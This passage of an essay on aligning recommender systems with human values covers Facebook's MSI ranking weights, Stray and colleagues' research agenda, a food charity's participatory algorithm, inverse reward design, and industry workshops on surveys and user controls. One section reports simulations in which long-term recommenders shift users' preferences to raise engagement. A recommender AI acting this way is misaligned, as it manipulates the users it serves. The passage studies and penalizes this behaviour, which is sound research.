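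Platforms can run a better test than outside researchers can, because they can randomly assign users to the old or new ranking. By a common rule of thumb, if answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting an effect of 0.1 points takes about 16 × 2²/0.1² = 6,400 people in each group, which large platforms could easily manage. But neither design captures harm that spreads beyond the people who get the new feed, which is a problem for a thesis about communities. If publishers write angrier posts because those rank higher, both groups read them, and comparing the groups doesn't reveal the resulting harm.

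Schiff and colleagues concede that it is hard to link changes in well-being to a particular product, but argue that this is a reason to improve the assessment rather than abandon it. They had no case studies in 2020, and Stray found no published examples of the comparison either.

### What the formula rewarded

The missing results on MSI began to come out in September 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed a large collection of internal documents. They also corrected the picture of how the measure worked. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report based on the documents, gives the points that Facebook used for the first half of 2018:

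| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment could count as significant if it had at least five different words or symbols. A five-word insult from a stranger would score 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nine times the starting value of a like.

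MSI was a weighted count of engagement. Surveys helped set the weights, a smaller role than Stray had inferred from the investor call. According to Metz, employees had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared. Facebook also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. So the weights at least partly reflected what would keep people posting.

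Falling engagement gave Facebook a reason to care about users' well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), published in the Wall Street Journal, reported that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017. In an internal training video, an employee explained that the company had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

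### Angrier posts

The change partly worked as intended. Material from close connections was more trustworthy, and users found it more meaningful. But according to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz describe, the harm from the weight on reshares and comments exceeded these benefits. When Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He pointed to the success of a BuzzFeed list of things white people say, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race.

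Peretti wasn't neutral, since his traffic depended on the algorithm. But Facebook's own analysis in November 2018 found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. Political parties in several countries told the company much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own tone, and nobody seems to have checked the estimate, but it fits Goodhart's law.

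Better evidence comes from cases where Facebook changed the formula and observed the effects. One part of it, downstream MSI, raised a post's rank if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In the spring of 2020, Facebook reduced this boost for civic and health information after early tests showed that doing so curbed false content. The integrity team wanted to extend the change. Zuckerberg was open to a test, but according to a memo about the meeting, he would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", so a metric that was supposed to represent well-being became a reason to reject a safety measure.

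The "angry" emoji is the most famous example. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook weighted it as five likes in 2017, four in 2018, one and a half in 2020 and zero from September of that year. By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. After the last cut, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and they were as active as before. Facebook changed other weights in the same revision, so the cut may not explain all of the improvement.

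A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that "love" had far more influence than "angry" because the two reactions carried the same weight and people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often. This is right about the totals, and it is a good reason to doubt that Facebook was mainly promoting rage. But it doesn't rebut the data scientists' finding, which concerned the particular posts that angry reactions boosted. Comments, at 30 points, probably mattered more than any emoji.

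### Facebook's answer

Facebook defended its motives and denied that it had caused political division. A spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that partisan divisions in the US had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook made the change knowing that people would spend less time on it, because research suggested it was the right thing to do, and that polarization had stayed flat or fallen in many countries where people use social media just as heavily. He also called the claim that Facebook pushes angry content for profit "deeply illogical" because its money comes from advertisers, according to CBS News' *Zuckerberg Says Idea That Facebook Prioritizes Profit Above Safety* (2021).

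Zuckerberg may be right about all of this without answering the criticism. A formula can reward angry posts even if nobody at the company wants it to, and trends in national polarization are weak evidence of which posts rose in the feed. The claim of sacrifice is also weaker than it sounds. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as predicted, but Metz describes an internal note that recorded increases during 2018 in revenue, daily users and time spent looking at feeds.

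In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing its daily users on Android phones in India. Its researchers suggested recommending more video, although the well-being research had warned against passive video. By the end of September Facebook had moved 11 countries to a mixture of MSI and video, according to Metz.

The episode partly confirms Stray's thesis but also carries a serious warning. The chief executive's goal, stated in terms of well-being, reached the product teams and the code, and it changed what billions of people saw. The proxy failed because Facebook could count comments but did not know whether they were pleasant. Facebook was also slow to revise the weights after its own surveys and data scientists had found problems, though Stray's process calls for exactly that kind of revision. Stray had written in 2020 that nobody could judge the change without published results,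 and the results that eventually came out were leaked. None of these reports gives a before-and-after measure of life satisfaction, so the effect of MSI on well-being is still unknown.

### Measurement since then

Facebook had a team studying well-being. When Fortune (2019) reported on it, Jennifer Grygiel, an outside academic, doubted that any research at Facebook could be independent while Zuckerberg controlled the company. Facebook shut the team down late that year, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Facebook Bad for You?* (2021). IT World Canada's *Facebook Reportedly Aware of ‘Problematic Issue’ Of Usage* summarizes the Journal's report as saying that about one in eight users in Facebook's surveys reported compulsive use that affected their sleep, work or relationships. In *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* (2021), Meta replied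 that the Journal had quoted selectively, that the company had a centrally coordinated research effort, and that it had introduced nearly ten products to support well-being since 2018. Such products can help people, but they don't change the goal of the ranking system.

The more recent disclosures described earlier cover narrower measures than life satisfaction. Meta and YouTube survey users about single items, X's published weights apply to users' actions in the app, and OpenAI tracks how often people return. A company could improve all of these numbers while its users' life satisfaction fell, and it would not detect the decline without asking them how satisfied they were with their lives.

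## The 2020–2021 research agenda on aligning recommender systems with human values

Well-being surveys were one of several remedies Stray had in mind in 2020. That summer he, Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented a short paper called *What are you optimizing for?* at a workshop on participatory machine learning at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Stray and Adler worked at the Partnership on AI, which had a project of the same name to document the metrics AI designers used and make human-centred ones standard practice. Hadfield-Menell was an alignment researcher at Berkeley and CHAI. When the paper appeared online in July 2021, it had two more authors, Vendrov and Nixon. The abstract and most of the reference list were the same, so the agenda seems to have changed little in that year.

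Stray and colleagues borrowed the value alignment problem from AI research, where it means making a system's behaviour fit the values of whoever it acts for. For recommenders, they took this to mean fitting recommendations to the goals of users, system designers and society. This includes the musicians and job applicants whom Vendrov and Nixon's definition had left out. But all these groups want different things, and Stray and colleagues did not say whose goals should come first. They wanted to give people "high-level, inclusive control" over what a system recommends.

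Researchers still cite the agenda, for example in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). That doesn't tell us whether anyone has built what it proposed.

### Values engineering

The agenda begins with past work at companies, where Stray and colleagues saw the same pattern in many cases and called it values engineering. Designers notice a problem and choose a concept that describes it (identification). They then find a repeatable way to spot instances of the concept (operationalization). Usually this is a classifier, a model trained on human-labelled examples to sort items into categories. Finally, they change the recommender to show items that fit the concept more or less often (adjustment).

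In an early case, Yahoo and Facebook tried to detect clickbait by dwell time, which is how long a reader stays on a page before coming back. Facebook also compared how often people clicked on a post with how often they shared it. These simple formulas could not capture clickbait, even though the concept is fairly uncontroversial, so Facebook and the news app Flipboard trained classifiers on headlines labelled by people. Stray and colleagues report that the classifiers worked better because they used more human feedback and a more flexible model.

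A company can apply such a classifier at three points:

- At training, engineers add the classifier's measure to the goals that the ranking model learns to meet.
- At launch, managers track how much clickbait the whole system shows and prefer new versions that show less.
- At serving, software removes flagged items or moves them down, sometimes after a person has checked them.

The choice can change which item a user sees. In the earlier example, the story about the actor's kitchen scored 0.50 and the renters' guide scored 0.35. Suppose a classifier gives the story a 0.8 probability of being clickbait and the guide 0.1, and the company subtracts c times that probability from each score at serving. The guide then ranks higher if 0.35 − 0.1c > 0.50 − 0.8c, which is true when c is above about 0.21. If the company instead used the clickbait metric only to decide which of two versions of the system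 to launch, neither score would change and this user would still see the kitchen story.

Toxic comments are harder, because people disagree about what counts as toxic. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, trained a toxicity model on labelled examples. Twitter tested it as part of a measure of healthy conversation, and the New York Times used it to sort readers' comments before moderators looked at them. Stray and colleagues warn that such models can misread comments in ways biased by race and gender.

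Even an unbiased classifier can be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose 200 of 10,000 comments are toxic, and the classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 180 toxic comments and 490 harmless ones, so 73% of the flagged comments are harmless. A newspaper can ask a moderator to read all 670, but a platform that automatically demotes them will penalize people for 490 harmless comments.

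Spotify used the same approach to promote fairness. A music service needs artists as well as listeners, and a few stars tend to get most of the attention. Spotify therefore called a playlist fair if it contained songs by artists at different levels of popularity. Software can check this easily, but the definition applies to playlists rather than to artists. If a thousand playlists each reserve one place for a little-known singer and all choose the same one, every playlist counts as fair even though no other little-known singer gets a place.

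### The problems designers notice

Stray and colleagues mainly criticized values engineering for being reactive. Companies deal with one problem at a time, often after it has become widespread, and each round of research, labelling and training takes months or years. A fix can also cause a new problem that is harder to measure, as with the move from clicks to time spent.

They also argued that the process favours problems that designers can see, which tend to be the ones that affect designers and their friends. It also favours designers' moral views, since designers decide what counts as a problem. This is plausible, but the paper gives no example of a harm that went unnoticed for this reason. A less reactive process would still need the second and third phases, because somebody has to turn a platform's values into numbers that a ranking system can use, however the platform chooses those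 values.

The agenda proposed work on better measures of alignment, participation by the people affected, systems that learn values through interaction, and reliance on people's considered judgments. For measures, Stray and colleagues pointed to well-being surveys and to development economists' work on agency, meaning people's ability to act on their own goals. They also wanted standard test data or procedures for each kind of recommender, so that researchers could compare results.

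In one of the agenda's examples, researchers at the telecoms company Telefónica measured well-being directly. They matched the suggestions in a mobile health app to users' personalities, for instance by recommending social activities to extroverts, and found a meaningful improvement in well-being. This was a much easier case than a news feed, since people presumably open a health app to feel better and its suggestions are few and specific.

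### A food charity's voting algorithm

For participation, the agenda relied on WeBuildAI, the food-donation project mentioned earlier. Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, the Pittsburgh charity involved, take surplus food from shops and caterers to organizations such as food pantries and shelters. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to find recipients for more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose convenient recipients, and 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organization saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the neediest places may get less.

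Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year helping people connected with the charity design an algorithm for these decisions. They recruited three employees, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers and six donors. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organizations should get a donation, given facts such as the travel time, the local poverty rate and the date of the last delivery. Software used the answers to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each fact. Each participant's model was a weighted sum, like a ranking function. Fifteen people also wrote a scoring rule by hand, and ten of them chose the learned model over their own rule as the one that represented them better.

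When a donation comes in, the software uses a Borda count to combine the rankings from all the participants' models. An option in kth place out of m gets m − k points from each ranking. All but one participant thought some groups should have more say than others. On average they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

Suppose there are three possible recipients. Pantry A is nearby in a comfortable area, pantry B is further away in a poorer one, and shelter C is furthest away in the poorest. If everyone within a group agrees, the count might look like this:

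| Group and votes | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 46 | A, B, C | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient organizations, 24 | C, B, A | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers, 19 | B, A, C | 19 | 38 | 0 |
| Donors, 11 | B, C, A | 0 | 22 | 11 |
| Total, 100 | | 111 | 130 | 59 |

B wins under the Borda count, helped by the fact that no group ranks it last, although A has 46 first-place votes and B only 30. At the charity, the software showed dispatchers the twelve highest-scoring organizations, and the dispatchers made the decision.

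Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had already allocated. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all. The index fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the algorithm. The median trip also got shorter, from 6.15 miles to 5.5, even though the charity had feared that a fairer system would mean more driving.

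These results are encouraging, but they don't show that participation caused the improvement. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so much of the gain in equality may have come from considering every organization, which dispatchers working from memory did not do. The algorithm also sent food to poorer places, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% compared with 18.3%. That is better evidence for the participants' influence, because random choice would not have favoured poor areas. Lee and colleagues built the tool into software the charity already used, but a test on past donations can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips.

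The project also gives some support to the complaint about what designers notice. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models showed that some gave just as much weight to recipients' needs. One employee said that an organization mostly hears from the people who complain.

### Who gets a vote

Even this careful project with a small charity gave nearly half the votes to the organization that ran it and none to the people who ate the food. Lee and colleagues explained that these clients generally knew nothing about how the food reached them, and that the charity didn't have their contact details for privacy reasons. Staff at the pantries and shelters spoke for them instead. The participants were volunteers, and all but one were white.

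A social media platform would find it much harder to decide whom to include. Non-users can be stakeholders too, so a platform with a large news feed might have to consult almost everyone in a country. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) describes a similar dispute over value-sensitive design, which also considers people whom a technology affects indirectly. Critics said this created too many participants to manage.

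A deeper objection is that voting on options doesn't address who chose them. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses software that assigns students to schools as its example, and argues that participation based on individual preferences may hold back social and distributive justice. Someone who ranks five bad schools cannot ask for a good one. Likewise, users who vote on how much a comment should count may be unable to vote for a feed without predictions.

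It is also unclear what a feed's users would vote on. The charity's participants all ranked the same organizations for the same donation, whereas each Facebook user has a different pool of posts. Users could vote on the weights in the ranking function, but few would know how changing the weight on replies from 5 to 4 would affect their feeds. In the accounts discussed earlier, Meta, YouTube and X don't describe anything like the charity's vote.

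### Treating the objective as evidence

A feed that scrolls endlessly or plays the next video automatically gives people few ways to say what they want. Stray and colleagues wanted recommenders to learn values through continuing exchanges with users. One method they suggested was inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell had helped develop for robots.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, note that designers write objectives with particular situations in mind. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on dirt and grass and never thinks about lava. A robot that takes her objective literally may drive into lava, because the objective includes no penalty for doing so. They propose that the robot should treat the objective as evidence of what she wants, taking into account where she tested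 it.

Let v be the weights that the designer wrote and w a guess at the weights that she really had in mind. The probability of each guess is

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

P(w) is how likely the guess seemed beforehand. φ(v) is what happens on average when the machine follows the written weights in the test environment, such as how much dirt and grass it crosses. The product w·φ(v) is the value of that behaviour if the guess is right. β measures how good the designer is at writing objectives, and a larger β makes the written weights stronger evidence. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every objective the designer could have written, so that a guess doesn't become more likely just because it assigns a high value to all behaviour.

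The same reasoning could apply to a feed. Suppose an engineer writes a ranking function that rewards only clicks, and tests it on posts that make nobody angry. She may care only about clicks, or she may also think anger is bad and give it a weight of −5. The test results would be the same either way, so the formula doesn't change the relative probabilities of the two possibilities. After launch, the system must choose between post X, with a 0.5 chance of a click and a 0.4 chance of making the user angry, and post Y, with a 0.3 chance of a click and no chance of anger. Under the written function, X scores 0.5 and Y scores 0.3. If the engineer dislikes anger, X is worth 0.5 − 5 × 0.4 = −1.5, while Y is still worth 0.3. A system that compares posts by their worst plausible value therefore chooses Y.

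Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this worst-case rule on simulated maps. The designer's map contained only dirt, grass and the target, while lava covered 5% of the new maps. In the simplest versions, where the robot could recognize each type of ground, it reliably avoided the lava. The task was much harder when the objective depended on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and the target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. This is a bad sign for recommenders, since values engineering depends on classifiers that will be applied to kinds of posts nobody has labelled.

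Caution also has a drawback, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. In a music service, the same rule could keep new artists out of playlists, the opposite of what Spotify wanted. The researchers thought it would be better for the machine to use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions, which is closer to the interaction proposed in the agenda.

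*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several objectives. A designer writes a separate objective for each environment, and the machine infers a single goal that would explain them all. An engineer could choose weights for family photos and then for political news without having to find one set that suits both. But the method assumes that the objectives are independent of one another given the true goal. If the engineer overvalues comments in every setting, the machine will count each repetition of the mistake as further evidence of the true goal.

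Neither work tested a recommender. The Twitter study discussed later used a related idea, inferring from several kinds of behaviour how much users valued posts. The small CTRL-Rec trial described earlier is a more direct example of interactive control by real users.

### Judgments on reflection

Stray and colleagues also proposed that systems learn from people's considered judgments instead of their immediate reactions, and found support for this in AI alignment, political philosophy and bioethics. A service could show people a monthly summary, similar to the one Vendrov and Nixon had suggested, give them time to think, and ask how well it matched their goals. Some technology companies had already used versions of this idea, called the "regret test".

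The food project suggests that improving people's judgments is less simple than giving them more information and time, because the way researchers asked the question changed the answer. When an administrator at the charity compared pairs of organizations, she thought about daily operations and gave a lot of weight to travel time. When she wrote a scoring rule, she gave more weight to income and poverty. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons because it fitted what mattered in practice. A man from a recipient organization chose his written rule, even though it predicted only 76% of his new choices and the model learned from his comparisons predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers.

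Both had reflected for hours, and they disagreed about which kind of reflection to trust. That disagreement doesn't make clicks as good a guide as reflection. Reflection helped one volunteer correct an inconsistency when she realized that she had sometimes favoured large organizations and sometimes small ones for no good reason, and decided that size shouldn't matter. It is less helpful when a person's practical judgment and stated principles are each consistent but conflict with each other.

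Models can predict some of these judgments. Fourteen participants answered 50 new questions, and the learned models matched about 83% of their choices on average, while the written rules matched about 78%. Guessing would have matched half. But the learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%, and the task was simple, with two options and at most eight facts about each.

A monthly judgment would be far harder to use. Someone who sees 200 posts a day would give one answer about 6,000 posts, and the platform couldn't tell which of them were worth seeing. Shah's worry about training on too few considered judgments applies here too, since the model would have to guess about most kinds of post. A platform could avoid the problem by comparing whole feeds. It could randomly assign each user to one of two ranking systems for a month, then keep the system that people rate more highly on reflection.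 The platform would then use reflective judgments to decide which system to launch, instead of including them in the ranking function.

### When the feed changes its users

By the end of the month, people may also have come to like what the feed shows them, so even their considered answers would partly reflect the recommender's influence. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, tried to detect and limit this effect in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022).

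Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content fits them or because people who hold them engage more. A system that uses reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement can therefore increase it by moving people towards those preferences. A short-sighted system, which optimizes only the choice of the next item, doesn't plan such shifts but may still cause them by accident.

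Carroll and colleagues used simulated users because researchers can never observe a real person's true preferences. The simulated users began with similar tastes and tended to choose items close to their current preferences. Each user's preference then shifted towards whatever would be easier to satisfy, given what they expected to see next. Carroll and colleagues made users more predictable in certain regions of taste. This created an incentive for the recommender to push users there, because it could get more engagement from predictable users.

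They then valued the items that users chose in three ways. The usual measure is engagement, which values an item by the user's preferences at the time. They also valued it by the preferences the user had started with, and by those the user would have developed with a random feed. The random feed was meant to approximate how tastes change without a recommender. A third system, also trained for the long term, tried to maximize the sum of all three. The averages over 1,000 simulated histories were as follows (the totals differ slightly from the columns because of rounding):

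| Value of chosen items by | Short-sighted system | Long-term system | Long-term system trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term system got the most engagement by concentrating users' preferences in one region. The items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their original tastes. A company that looked only at engagement would have called this system the best of the three. The short-sighted system shifted users' preferences in the same direction but less strongly, so a short planning horizon reduces the problem without removing it.

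Training on all three measures largely prevented the shift. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or by 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. Compared with the short-sighted system, the loss was about 8%. YouTube's decision to accept a temporary fall of half a percent in watch time, described earlier, gives some idea of how a company might see either figure.

The third system's high total is also weak evidence that users were better off. The system was trained to maximize that total, so the result mainly shows that the training worked. Starting preferences are a poor standard for judging changes such as learning to enjoy jazz, and a random feed is a doubtful model of how preferences develop naturally. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless changes. They meant it as a cautious way to flag large shifts for further investigation.

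To use the method, a platform would need to predict these shifts before launch. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on simulated histories that contained only the items offered and the ones people chose, which is the data a real platform would have. The model estimated preferences almost as well as a method built with exact knowledge of how the simulated users worked, and it correctly predicted the general drift in preferences under a random feed.

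The model was less accurate about the system that most needed checking, an ordinary long-term recommender trained on the model's own predictions. The model predicted a total of 7.17 for this recommender, but the true total was 3.36. It still ranked the recommender below the penalized system, which is what matters for choosing between them. On a real platform, engineers could compare predicted clicks with actual clicks but could not observe true preferences, so they would not know how large the error was. Carroll and colleagues also warn that real people's preferences are more complex, and that they deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. Their results are still only simulated, and the accounts of ranking from Meta, YouTube and X discussed earlier mention no test of this kind.

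## The Partnership on AI workshop of September 2020

Soon after Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell first presented their agenda, the Partnership on AI brought together 40 people to discuss the same problem. The participants included researchers from several disciplines, product managers from platforms, policy experts, journalists and civil-society representatives. They discussed how recommenders choose content today, what the goal should be if not engagement, and which new technical methods could support such a goal. Stray wrote the workshop's report, which the Partnership on AI published in January 2021.

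Participants heard talks and took a well-being survey to see how such measures work. They also contributed to a reading list that Partnership on AI called the first bibliography on recommender alignment. The list included *Inverse Reward Design* under alignment algorithms and a study of which artists Spotify's listeners hear under fairness. Other headings covered well-being, polarization, audits, policy and participation.

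The polarization and audit entries did not all support the critics of recommender systems. One study found that polarization in the United States had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Another found that people's viewing of far-right videos on YouTube matched their habits elsewhere on the web, which makes it harder to blame the recommender. In a third, researchers paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that their well-being improved slightly and their polarization fell slightly. A reader of the whole list would probably have concluded that feeds have a modest effect on these outcomes.

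### Defining good news coverage

The workshop's central difficulty was measurement. Platforms have to use clicks, comments, the text of each item and the user's location to judge whether an article is credible or a set of articles is diverse. Some qualities are easy to define in measurable terms. For example, a designer can define "timely" as posted within the last day and gradually lower the scores of older items.

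News quality is much harder, as the News Quality Initiative (NewsQ) had found. According to Credibility Coalition's *NewsQ*, the initiative belongs to a centre for entrepreneurial journalism at the Craig Newmark Graduate School of Journalism and tries to get algorithms to rank good journalism higher. It asked panels of journalists and technologists to define goals for selecting news. The panel on opinion journalism wanted platforms to label opinion pieces and separate them from news, but publishers don't use those labels consistently, so a classifier trained on them would learn the inconsistencies. One journalist said that his profession's confusion about its own standards "has only travelled downstream to platforms".

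NewsQ counted how many outlets appeared among the top five local news stories for each place. In the feed for Des Moines, Iowa, four outlets supplied 85 of the 100 top articles. NewsQ called for more variety but did not give an acceptable number of outlets, and the count alone probably could not supply one. If only four newsrooms in the city do their own reporting, 85 may be about right. A rule requiring five different outlets in the top five would be easy to program, but five outlets running the same news agency story would satisfy it.

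### Better controls

Giving people more control would avoid some of these arguments, because each user could decide what a good feed is. Workshop participants wanted controls that do more than hide a single post. Users might adjust the proportions of different topics, or how much the platform's estimate of a source's credibility affects the ranking of posts. As they moved a slider, the app could show which posts would appear or disappear.

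But the participants who ran recommenders said that only 1–2% of their users adjusted any control. Even if controls became ten times as popular, at least 80% of users would still have the default feed. Poor design may explain some of the low use, since few people can tell what "see less often" will do. People's satisfaction with a control is not good evidence that it works, because one study on the reading list found that users appreciated controls that had no effect.

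Later evidence mostly supports the low figure. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, reported on another daylong workshop, whose 18 participants represented seven major platforms, three universities and an institute. Most of the platforms said that a few percent of users at most used controls other than following accounts. One had raised participation as much as tenfold through better placement and prompting. An internal Meta document from 2021 shows how much the default matters. When people had to choose to hide their like counts, 0.72% did so, but when Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

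Negative feedback controls can improve people's feeds even when few people use them. On Facebook, people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which the company trained a model on signals such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post to predict what each person would dislike. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content became 8–10% less common. But some people report or block posts to suppress an opponent, so platforms have had to cap these signals or estimate how far to trust each user.

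More expressive controls have since arrived. TikTok added sliders for topics such as sport and travel in 2024, according to Infobae's *Estas redes sociales permiten a los usuarios elegir el contenido que verán* (2026). Instagram now lists the interests it attributes to users and lets them ask for more or less of each. It introduced this for short videos in December 2025 and extended it to the whole app in June 2026. Users still can't ask for more posts from the accounts they follow, as Bell notes in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026). On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people had been jokingly addressing posts to the algorithm, and Meta made this a feature, according to Leech's *How to train your algorithm* (2026). Since June 2026 users have been able to make such requests privately, but each request lasts only one, three or seven days, so someone who permanently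 wants less stressful news has to repeat it every week.

Social Media Today's *Threads Expands Manual Algorithm Control Option* predicts that most people won't use these tools, and that they will benefit the company mainly by offering reassurance. That fairly described earlier controls. The new ones accept ordinary language, which may help, but people who wouldn't click a button may also be unwilling to write a sentence.

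### Standard survey questions

Most users never adjust anything, so their default feed has to be based on other evidence of what they value. Workshop participants proposed standardized survey questions. Platforms could predict users' answers and use the predictions in the ranking function, as described earlier. If every platform asked the same questions, outsiders could also compare the platforms.

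The more often a platform asks its users questions, the fewer of them answer. The resulting shortage of data makes predictions of users' answers poor. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation (0.2²). But even weak predictions can be useful across millions of posts. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

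Platforms got quite different survey answers depending on whether they asked if a post made the user angry or if it would make people angry. Because almost everyone picks 4 or 5 on five-point scales, YouTube tried a scale on which four of the five options were favourable, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

This sensitivity also lets companies choose the question that suits them. Participants in the 2024 workshop noted that a platform could try questions until it found an innocuous one whose answers justified a more controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Users who answer such a question don't know what they are endorsing, though limiting misinformation may be a good aim. This seems a stronger argument for shared questions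 than convenience is.

Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop were using surveys about individual items. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a later commentary, found such use "far from pervasive", perhaps because it also looked at smaller services. Pinterest uses surveys about qualities such as inspiration to check new ranking models before launch. The companies still write their own questions. The nearest thing to a common measure may come from the University of Southern California's Neely Center, which has replicated many of the platforms' findings about bad experiences.

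Surveys about life as a whole, which the workshop also discussed alongside IEEE 7010, have proved even harder to use. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically shift measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. They also cite a 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people, which found no difference in general well-being between users with the new "meaningful social interactions" ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Press accounts of the ranking change omitted this result. If the groups were equal in size, the survey would probably have detected a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, so any direct effect on the average user was tiny. The comparison could not measure any harm from angrier posts that reached both groups.

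### Paying users for better data

A company can rarely learn from voluntary surveys how one person's opinion changes over time. Workshop participants proposed paying a panel of users to answer a question every day. If 10,000 people did so for a year, the company would have 365 answers from each person, or 3.65 million in total. It could then see whether someone who enjoyed a month of political videos still thought well of her feed at the end of it.

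Payment should reduce survey fatigue, but it won't make the panel representative, because people who will answer daily questions for money may differ from everyone else. The participants also hoped to use such data, with reinforcement learning, to find what makes panellists answer more positively. The report did not discuss the danger that a system rewarded for better answers could change what users are willing to call good instead of improving the feed. The simulations by Carroll and colleagues described earlier show how this can happen. To detect such a change, the company would need to keep some panellists on an unchanged feed and compare their tastes with those of the rest.

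Researchers have since tried parts of the idea. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a two-year collaboration between Meta employees and academics on an experimental Facebook feed that responds to volunteers' feedback over several months. Other researchers worked without a platform's help, using a browser extension to rearrange what people saw. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), they randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to a control group or one of five alternative rankings for six months around the 2024 US presidential election.

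On average, the alternative rankings reduced affective polarization, which is dislike of the other political side, by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties, each on a 100-point scale, narrowed by 1.5 points. Active use fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X, so the rankings did not consistently reduce engagement. By the rule of thumb used earlier, reliably detecting an effect of 0.03 takes about 17,800 people in each group, almost twice the size of the whole study. Adjusting for people's earlier answers can reduce that number considerably, but the result still needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the exact size of the effect.

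### Ranking whole feeds

All of these measures could go into a score for each item, but the quality of a feed also depends on the combination of items in it. The report's example was a news ranker that fills its top ten places with stories about Donald Trump because each one gets high engagement.

Better scores cannot reliably prevent this. Suppose a feed has room for two stories, and the candidates are two about an election and two about housing. The user would like one of each. The models give both election stories 0.50 and both housing stories 0.40:

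| Rule | Each election story | Each housing story | The feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each item alone | 0.50 | 0.40 | Two election stories |
| Add 0.05 for housing | 0.50 | 0.45 | Two election stories |
| Add 0.15 for housing | 0.50 | 0.55 | Two housing stories |
| Halve a story's score if its topic has already appeared | 0.50, then 0.25 | 0.40, then 0.20 | One of each |

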